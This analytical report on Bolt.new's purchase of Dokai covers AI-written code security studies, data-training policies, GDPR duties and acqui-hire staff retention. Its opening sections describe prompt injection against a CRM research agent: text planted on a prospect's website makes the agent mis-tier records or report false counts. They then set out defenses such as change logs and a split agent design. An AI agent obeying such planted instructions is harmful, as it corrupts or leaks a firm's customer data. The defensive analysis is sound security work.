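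The log should record the old and new values for each change, along with its source and time, so that the firm can undo mistakes. Suppose planted text makes the agent put all 500 companies in tier C, and salespeople correct 20 of them by hand before anyone finds the cause. The firm can use the log to restore the old tier in the 480 records that still contain the agent's entry and leave the other 20 alone. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

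None of this prevents a leak, and a log can't undo one. A safer design splits the job between a research agent and a short program that doesn't use a language model. The agent receives only a company's name and web address, searches the web, and returns the employee count. It has no access to the CRM. The program checks that the answer is a plausible whole number and saves it. Because the program accepts only a number, instructions planted on the bakery chain's website can't get through. At worst, the saved count would be false. If the site listed 6,400 employees instead of 640, the chain would score 90 points instead of 70 and stay in tier A.

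Splitting the job means the research agent can't use the salesperson's notes to work out which of two similarly named companies to look up, so it will make more ordinary mistakes. Splitting is probably still worthwhile for employee counts. A job such as writing a personal reply to a customer would be harder to split, because it needs both private history and a way to send the result. Having a person approve the reply before it is sent makes more sense in that case.

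Bolt.new's connectors leave much of this to the user, since every action a connected tool offers is on by default. A related problem is that the finished renewals page's server function may use a single key that can read every contract in the CRM. The CRM then receives only that key, so it can't apply its usual rules about which employee may see what. The page has to apply those rules itself, using code that AI wrote.

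### Where the 45% figure comes from

Bolt.new acknowledges on its blog that AI-written code is often insecure, and puts its failure rate in security checks at "a flat 45 percent", whichever model wrote it. *Security belongs in the platform, not in your backlog*, Bolt.new's announcement of its security agent, attributes the figure to a 2025 study by Veracode. Veracode sells tools that scan software for security flaws, so it benefits from concern about them, but it has described its method openly.

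Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), which reprints the original study, describes 80 coding tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. Each task gave a model one function with a piece missing and a comment explaining what the piece should do. A programmer could write the missing code safely or with a particular security flaw, and Veracode used five tasks for each combination of language and flaw. The prompts did not mention security. Veracode scanned the results with its own software and found the flaw in 45% of them across more than 100 models.

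The 45% figure is therefore a failure rate on tasks that could all be completed insecurely. It doesn't mean that 45% of all AI-written code is insecure, because much of an application's code, such as the layout of a table, carries no such risk. Veracode (2025) found failure rates of 72% for Java and 43% for JavaScript, the language that matters most for Bolt.new.

The claim that the choice of model makes no difference was already wrong when Bolt.new repeated the figure. In its October 2025 update, Veracode reported that GPT-5 Mini had passed 72% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a time Bolt.new's default model, had passed 50%. Veracode's latest edition, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026), reports an almost unchanged average pass rate of 56%. GPT-5.5, the best of the 11 models on its new leaderboard, passed 68%. Models that reason before answering did somewhat better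 than those that don't (56% against 51%), while model size made almost no difference.

The average also combines very different results for the four kinds of flaw, which Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) lists separately:

| Flaw | What can happen | Pass rate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | An attacker can read data that should be secret | 87% |
| SQL injection | A visitor's input changes a database command | 83% |
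| Cross-site scripting | A visitor's input runs as code in someone else's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | A visitor's input creates false entries in a log | 12% |

Cross-site scripting may be less of a danger in Bolt.new's applications than the low score suggests, because the frameworks that most modern web applications use block much of it automatically. But Veracode did not test whether an application shows each user only the records they are allowed to see, which matters more for the renewals page than any of the four flaws it did test.

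### Tests on larger pieces of software

Academic researchers have since tested agents on larger and harder work. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each one at three scales: a function, the whole file, or a larger part of the project. The agent had to write the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked, and also replayed an attack against the running program.

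The six agents wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1%. The best agent did this in all three versions of 12% of the vulnerabilities. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier test in which the best combination of agent and model achieved a similar 23.8%. That test covered only C and C++, which Bolt.new does not use for the server side of its projects.

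These scores are much lower than Veracode's, partly because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks. They favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects, and professional programmers had already made every one of these mistakes. They also found that agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. If the payroll manager doesn't write that account managers may see only their own customers' contracts, the agent has no way to know it.

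Adding security requirements to an agent's prompt helps. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had AI build six web applications twice, using the same prompt with and without a section of security requirements. The versions built with the requirements had 24 confirmed flaws, none rated high or critical, while the others had 51. Andročec generated each version only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

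The most direct evidence about live applications comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), which examined 200 online, open-source applications that AI had written almost entirely. It found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two-thirds of them of high or critical severity, and 91% of the applications had at least one vulnerability. Broken access control, where an application lets people see or do things they shouldn't, was among the most common kinds.

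Broken access control in a healthcare provider's application exposed a large amount of customer information. Deng and colleagues also cite an official record from 2025 of a flaw in sites built with Lovable. Those sites' databases had inadequate rules about who could read which rows, so an attacker could get users' data without signing in. The sample came from Lovable and Claude Code, so it doesn't give a rate for Bolt.new. Public projects may also be built less carefully than a company's internal ones. But Bolt.new's databases rely on the same kind of row rules, so the payroll firm could make the same mistake.

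### Bolt.new's protections

Anyone who can visit a site built with Bolt.new can also send requests straight to its database, so hiding a contract on the screen doesn't protect it. Row-level security protects it by checking each request against rules about who may read or change which rows. Bolt turns this on for the tables it creates, but if the user has not asked for a sign-in page, the agent may write rules that let every visitor view, change and delete the data.

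A free check in the database settings warns about rules with no conditions. It would not warn the payroll firm about a rule that lets every signed-in employee read every contract, because that rule has a condition and might be what the firm wants. The manager can look for such a mistake by signing in as each of two account managers and trying to open the other's contracts.

Bolt made access private by default for tables created after 30 October 2026, so an application needs explicit permission to read or write them. If the agent doesn't grant permission, the page now shows an error that someone will notice, whereas a missing restriction under the old default could have gone unnoticed for months. The change does not affect existing databases, and it doesn't protect records when the agent grants permission too widely.

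Customers on paid plans can also run a security audit of the whole project before they publish. An agent looks for problems such as broken access control and exposed passwords, repairs most of them, and lists anything the user has to do. Bolt allows 30 audits a day and charges no tokens for them. In its announcement, Bolt calls the agent "a first pass, not a replacement" for a company's other security tools.

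Caution is sensible because Bolt.new has not published the share of flaws that its audit finds, and results for other agents are poor. *SecProbe* (2026) tested nine models on 353 artificial tasks that involved finding and repairing vulnerabilities, and the best combination of model and software completed 28.33% of them. Flaws in real applications may be easier or harder to find and repair.

Bolt.new's audit is also quick, at two to three minutes. Bolt.new pays for the tokens the audit uses, which gives it a reason to keep the audit short. Deng and colleagues ran four AI audits on each application, and the average works out to nearly ten minutes and 3.6 million tokens per audit. They found 2,125 possible vulnerabilities after removing duplicates, but only 56% remained after further checks by an agent and by people. An audit that repairs problems automatically may therefore change code that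 was fine, though Bolt.new users can go back to a saved version.

Role-based access controls who can work on a project. A viewer can look at it and copy it, an editor can prompt the agent and change the code, and a co-owner can also publish. According to Bolt's *Team settings*, team members are viewers by default, and outsiders can join a project only if an administrator allows it. An administrator can also make every published site private. These settings would keep strangers off the renewals page. But if a private site admits everyone with a company email address, an intern can open the page too, and only the rules inside the application determine which contracts the intern sees.

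### Training on customers' projects

In the summer of 2026, Bolt's *Security that keeps up with you* promised that customers' code and prompts were "never used to train foundation models". But since 7 October, a new setting, on by default in most of the world, has let Bolt.new train AI models on a user's projects and chats. According to Bolt's *Account settings*, it covers content from that date onwards and any older content that a user submits to the agent again. Turning it off does not affect the user's plan.

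StackBlitz's *Privacy Policy* (2026) also allows the company to sell other AI developers licences to datasets made from this content, which goes further than the setting's name suggests. The company promises to remove identifying details before it licenses the data, but does not describe the same step for training its own models. It does exclude material it has identified as sensitive, such as health data. When a user opts out, StackBlitz stops selecting their content, but it does not retrain existing models or recall datasets it has already delivered. The company estimates that a Bolt Forge user's data is worth about $6.50 a month.

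The regional rules differ slightly between the two documents. In the account settings, the option is off by default for accounts in the EU, the UK and Switzerland, so users there can apparently turn it on. Under the privacy policy, StackBlitz does not use content from those accounts for training or licensing at all. The same rule covers the rest of the European Economic Area and accounts whose location the company can't determine.

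The policy excludes organisation-managed accounts from training unless the organisation's administrator enables it. It also excludes accounts with a separate written agreement on training. Enterprise customers should therefore be excluded by default, and Teams customers probably are too, but this passage of the policy mentions neither plan. Bolt's account settings do not mention the exception, and its list of team settings has no training switch. A Teams customer who wants to be sure of exclusion could ask for written confirmation and have each member turn the training setting off in the meantime.

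Personal workspaces are the larger gap, because team members may keep one by default and training is on there in most countries. If the payroll manager pasted ten customer records into a chat in a personal workspace to fix a fault in the table, those records could become training material. An administrator can stop members from using their work email address for one, but nothing in Bolt.new stops them from using a private address.

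Customer agreements, not the policy, govern the personal data inside the applications that customers build. StackBlitz makes users responsible for ensuring that their published projects comply with privacy law.

### Personal data about prospects

The main European law for an agent that researches sales prospects is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers personal data, which includes the name, job title and work email address of the bakery chain's payroll manager, even if they appear on a public website, but not the chain's employee count. The GDPR can also apply to an American company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

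A company needs a legal basis for collecting such details. For sales research it usually relies on "legitimate interests", which requires it to weigh its own interest against the person's. It should collect only what it needs and keep it accurate. Because the details did not come from the person, the company must tell them within a month, or at the first contact if sooner, that it has their data and where it got it. It also needs a contract with any supplier that processes the data on its behalf, which would include the maker of a sales agent. Rules on marketing emails are separate and vary between countries.

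Regulators enforce these duties. In December 2024 the French data protection authority fined Kaspr €240,000. Kaspr sold contact details gathered from LinkedIn and other sites, including some whose visibility users had limited.

People can also object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the company then has to stop. Stopping is harder when an agent fills gaps in the records every night. If the payroll firm simply deletes its contact at the bakery chain, the agent may find the same person again when it fills the empty field. The firm has to keep a short list of people who have objected, and the program has to check it before saving any name.

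## Do small purchases like this one deliver what buyers announce?

Bolt.new promised the first features based on Dokai's technology for autumn 2026. On 23 November, six weeks after the deal, its public release notes contained nothing credited to Dokai and nothing like the autonomous agents it had described. No later notes or announcement of such a feature had surfaced by 5 December. The company still had until 21 December, when autumn ends.

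### The first eight weeks

Bolt.new released many other updates in October and November. Users can now pin comments to a page and send them to the agent as a prompt, publish a site from a phone, and update skills they imported from GitHub. The company also rearranged its billing and settings pages. It probably started most of this work before Dokai's staff arrived, so these releases are weak evidence about the purchase.

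Bolt.new may have given a few large customers something privately. Its notes include features that only Teams customers can use, such as shared project templates, so a general release to business customers would probably have appeared there, though a trial with three or four companies might not have. Some competitors advertise even their trials. According to DesignEng Index's *Week of Nov 16 to 22, 2026* (2026), a summary of changes to design and coding tools, Replit told enterprise teams on 20 November that they could request early access to publishing in their own Azure accounts.

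If a Bolt.new agent checked the payroll firm's contracts against the CRM every night, with the manager's browser closed, and repaired the renewals page when something had changed, that would suggest Bolt.new had added Dokai's technology. Bolt.new had no documented way to do this before the purchase. A new connection to a CRM would not be enough evidence, because Bolt.new's *Release Notes* date the first MCP connectors to February or March 2026, more than six months before the deal.

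Competitors released similar features while Bolt.new's customers waited. Replit's Missions also came out on 20 November. A user agrees on a goal, a budget and the steps that need approval, and agents then plan, build and test until they reach the goal. A day earlier, Lovable had updated its agent to keep building while it waits for a user's answers, though it still stops before steps that are hard to undo. DesignEng Index does not credit either feature to an acquisition.

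### Is this an acqui-hire?

The Dokai deal looks at least partly like an acqui-hire, a purchase made mainly to employ a company's staff. The plan to integrate Dokai's technology is evidence against this, but the commitment is loose. If Dokai's engineers used what they had learned from their old orchestration layer to write a new one for Bolt.new, Bolt.new could fairly call it "based on Dokai's technology" even if it contained none of Dokai's code.

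Deals that combine staff and technology became more common in 2025, according to Lindsey Mignano, a lawyer whose comments CryptoRank reproduced. One reason she gave was the rush to bring AI products to market. Bolt.new's self-imposed deadline of a few months fits her explanation.

Bolt.new could lose more of what it bought if Dokai's value is mostly its engineers' experience with live CRMs rather than its code. The buyer keeps the code, but *Startup Acquisitions* (2023), a theoretical paper on acqui-hires, points out that a company gains no property rights over the people it takes on. The engineers can take their experience to another employer.

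*Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) shows that a company can also gain by buying a startup just to remove the main rival employer for people with rare skills. The buyer can then pay those people less because they have fewer other places to work. This motive is unlikely to explain Bolt.new's purchase, since engineers who build AI agents in San Francisco have many other potential employers.

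### How many of the staff stay?

The best evidence on what happens to acquired staff comes from *Organizational Mismatch* (2020) by J. Daniel Kim, a management researcher at the Wharton School. The paper uses US Census Bureau records that link workers to employers. It covers about 3,700 purchases between 1990 and 2011 of high-tech startups less than ten years old, and 230,000 people who moved to the buyer as a result.

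Because many people leave any new job, Kim compared the acquired workers with ordinary hires who joined the same buyer in the same year, had also worked elsewhere before, and were similar in earnings, age and gender. In the calendar year after they joined, 34% of the acquired workers left, against 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap then narrowed, and over three years acquired workers were about 15% more likely to leave.

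Kim's explanation is that most acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, did not choose their employer. Kim told Somers, "People who work at startups join a startup for a reason." Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* that many want a small, entrepreneurial company but find themselves in a large one with formal procedures.

To test this, Kim looked at where people who left each company before the deal had gone. If 60% of the startup's leavers had joined other startups, for example, and only 30% of the buyer's had, Kim classed the startup as more entrepreneurial and counted a mismatch. Acquired workers with a mismatch left more often than those without one, by roughly 50% in the first year relative to ordinary hires. A mismatch made almost no difference to how often ordinary hires left, presumably because they knew what they were joining.

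Alternatively, buyers may have wanted the technology and dismissed the staff once they had it. The records don't distinguish resignations from dismissals. Kim counted only people who had worked for the buyer for at least two quarters, which excludes those it never wanted. Kim also found no meaningful difference between startups with and without patents, but the patent comparison is not very convincing for software, because a startup can have valuable code and no patents. The records also don't include people's jobs, so some of the leavers may have been accountants or recruiters whose work the buyer's own staff already did. Mismatch probably explains some of the departures, and redundancies could explain others.

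Suppose Dokai had six employees besides its founders (an invented number). At Kim's rates, about four of the six would still be at Bolt.new after the first year, compared with about five of six ordinary hires. If each person decides independently, the chance that all six stay is about 8% (0.66⁶), compared with 46% for the ordinary hires. Losing two people would be manageable if several of the six understood the orchestration layer, but much worse if one of the two had written most of it.

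Some of Kim's other results help to predict whether Dokai would do better or worse than this:

- Founders who stay. Kim (2024), in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of the study, reports a smaller gap when the founders remained together at the buyer. Patia is joining Bolt.new and Atmadja probably is too, which is a good sign.
- Separate teams. The gap was also smaller when the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. Bolt.new is putting Dokai's staff into its existing AI organisation, so it probably gives up this advantage.
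- Time together. People who had worked at the startup for longer were more likely to stay, relative to ordinary hires. Dokai's founding date and its employees' length of service are unknown.
- The buyer's experience. In the 2020 draft, each earlier startup purchase went with a departure rate 0.9 percentage points lower, compared with an average of around 60%. Experienced buyers were no better at avoiding a mismatch, but they kept more of the staff. This is Bolt.new's first acquisition.

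Bolt.new is also unusually young for a buyer. StackBlitz was founded in 2017, so it would probably still have counted as a startup under Kim's age limit. An engineer who left a large company for Dokai to avoid committees may be comfortable at Bolt.new. Dokai's staff may therefore be less likely to leave than the average worker in the study, since many of those workers moved to much older companies.

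The study is least informative about very small startups. It covers 230,000 workers, about 62 per purchase, and leaves out founders and the earliest employees because they may have had a say in the deal. Those people could be most of the staff at a company of Dokai's probable size. Kim reports that the results hold when they are included, but larger startups dominate the average, so it is weak evidence about a team of eight.

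Employees also often leave startups that nobody buys. Carta, whose software manages startups' share ownership, estimates that about half of employees leave within three years. Some of the people Bolt.new may lose would probably have left Dokai anyway.

### Do the old findings apply to AI companies?

Among the acquired workers Kim studied, the best-paid quarter were especially likely to leave, but only from the second year. Kim suggests they were waiting for their shares. Contracts in such deals often release shares over three or four years, with none in the first year, so leaving early means giving up a lot of money. Kim studied deals only up to 2011, and the market for AI engineers has changed a lot since then.

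Engineers with experience of AI agents have very good offers elsewhere. *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tripled its value between May and December 2026. Its new valuation is about 111 times Bolt.new's last reported one. A company with that much money can replace the shares an engineer would give up by leaving.

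Bolt.new can't rely much on contracts to prevent this. Buyers often ask acquired staff to sign non-compete agreements, but California, where Dokai was based, does not enforce most of them. It makes an exception for people who sell their own business, so Bolt.new may have been able to bind the founders but probably not their employees.

Staff may also leave to start companies. Kim (2020), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, found that acquisitions substantially increased the rate at which startup employees left to found their own companies, and suggested that a new owner may neglect their ideas. Dokai's abandoned first product is an obvious idea for its team to pursue, since investors were still funding similar startups in November 2026.

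### What happened after similar purchases

Kim studied people rather than products, and no comparable figures have surfaced on how many acquired products survive. A few deals illustrate what can happen, but they are too few to give a survival rate.

Airtable's purchase of Dopt looks most like the Dokai deal. Airtable, which sells software for building business databases without code, said in *Accelerating our solutions, AI development with two acquisitions* that Dopt's team had joined its AI group and would speed up the development of AI features. It closed Dopt's products on 15 August 2024. Airtable has since launched Superagent, a product in which several agents work together, but outsiders can't tell how much of it came from Dopt's team.

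Ramp, a financial software company, was more open about wanting staff. TBPN Digest's *Ramp acquires Jolt AI to accelerate internal engineering productivity* (2025) reports that Ramp's engineering leader described the purchase as a way to recruit exceptional people, including math Olympiad winners. Jolt AI had made tools for programmers, and its team was to work on Ramp's internal projects, so the deal could succeed without giving Ramp's customers a new feature.

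Salesforce bought Doti, whose agents search a company's internal information. It wanted Doti's staff for its research centre in Israel and planned to use their expertise in a single search system that employees could reach through Slack. Salesforce already had a search product and a large research organisation, so it could fit the new team into existing work. Bolt.new is much smaller and has to learn how to integrate an acquisition as it goes.

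| Deal | What the buyer announced | What is known since |
|---|---|---|
| Airtable and Dopt, 2024 | Faster development of AI features | Airtable closed Dopt's products |
| Ramp and Jolt AI, October 2025 | Better internal tools for Ramp's engineers | No public measure of the result |
| Salesforce and Doti, completed December 2025 | One search system for people and agents | No feature publicly credited to Doti has surfaced |
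| Baseten and Blaxel, September 2026 | Blaxel stays open while Baseten builds on it | Too early to judge |
| Bolt.new and Dokai, October 2026 | Autonomous agents connected to CRMs and databases, in autumn | None in the notes of 23 November |

Bolt.new's announcement is easier to check than most because it gave a season and described the features. Buyers have little reason to report back on a small deal. The announcement would embarrass them if the deal failed, and a successful feature usually appears under the buyer's own name, so Bolt.new could deliver everything it promised without mentioning Dokai again.

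The Dopt case is a warning for Dokai's existing customers. Once a startup's engineers work full time on the buyer's product, someone still has to fix the old product whenever a CRM changes, and a buyer that earns little from that product may prefer to close it. A sales team that uses Dokai's agents should at least export its scoring rules and the company data it has collected.

### Could Bolt.new have done it another way?

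Bolt.new could have hired people one at a time, who would have chosen to join, and on Kim's figures more of them would have stayed. But hiring six specialists could take many months, and they would then have to learn to work together. Kim notes that outsiders often can't tell who did the important work in a successful team, so a company that hires two of its members may pick the wrong two. Buying the whole team avoids that problem, though it brings in any weaker members too.

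Bolt.new could have built the technology itself. It added connectors, skills, prompt queueing and a security agent in 2026 without buying a company, and competitors have released agents that pursue longer goals. Storing an agent's progress and retrying failed steps are familiar engineering problems. Learning how large companies' CRMs differ is harder, because a new team learns much of that from failures at real customers.

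Bolt.new has often relied on other companies' technology. The second version of its service started with Anthropic's Claude Agent, and Bolt promised that customers would soon be able to switch between leading models. *Bolt.new launches Forge for Pro users with open models* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company worked on Bolt Forge with Arcee AI, which trains open models. Bolt.new could similarly have licensed an orchestration layer. A licence is easier to end than an acquisition, but the supplier can raise its price or sell the same software to Lovable.

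Basic CRM access was already easy to get. From 20 November 2025, HubSpot offered a connector that let Claude update its customers' CRM records and showed sales staff only the deals they had permission to see. In April, Agno's *Connect agents directly to Salesforce CRM with SalesforceTools* (2026) announced ready-made tools that let agents search Salesforce records and answer questions about accounts. With tools like these, a developer could probably connect an agent to the payroll firm's CRM within days. The developer would still have to handle duplicate records, lost connections and salespeople's edits, which Dokai's team had experience doing.

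So the case for buying rests mainly on time. Suppose the purchase lets Bolt.new offer unattended CRM work six months earlier than it could have done alone, and 20 companies sign contracts for it at the $100,000 list price on AWS Marketplace. These are invented figures, apart from the price and Simons's margin of nearly 70%. The extra gross profit is:

20 contracts × $100,000 a year × 70% × 0.5 years = $700,000

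If departures cut the time saved to three months, the gain falls to $350,000. The gain is much larger if the delay would have lost customers permanently. If 10 of the 20 customers would otherwise have chosen Lovable, and each would have stayed with Bolt.new for four years, those 10 contracts alone bring in $2.8 million of gross profit before selling costs.

The case against the purchase is that Bolt.new may have paid for things it could get elsewhere. Connectors to CRMs are cheap, better models may need less orchestration, and Dokai's employees, who are harder to replace, can resign. Bolt.new has also never combined another company's software with its own, and its engineers have to do so while keeping the main service running.

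Which case is stronger depends on how much more Bolt.new paid than it would have cost to hire similar people. An extra few hundred thousand dollars would be easy to justify with the figures above, even if some of the staff left. To justify an extra $10 million, Bolt.new would need to win about 36 four-year customers that it would otherwise have lost.
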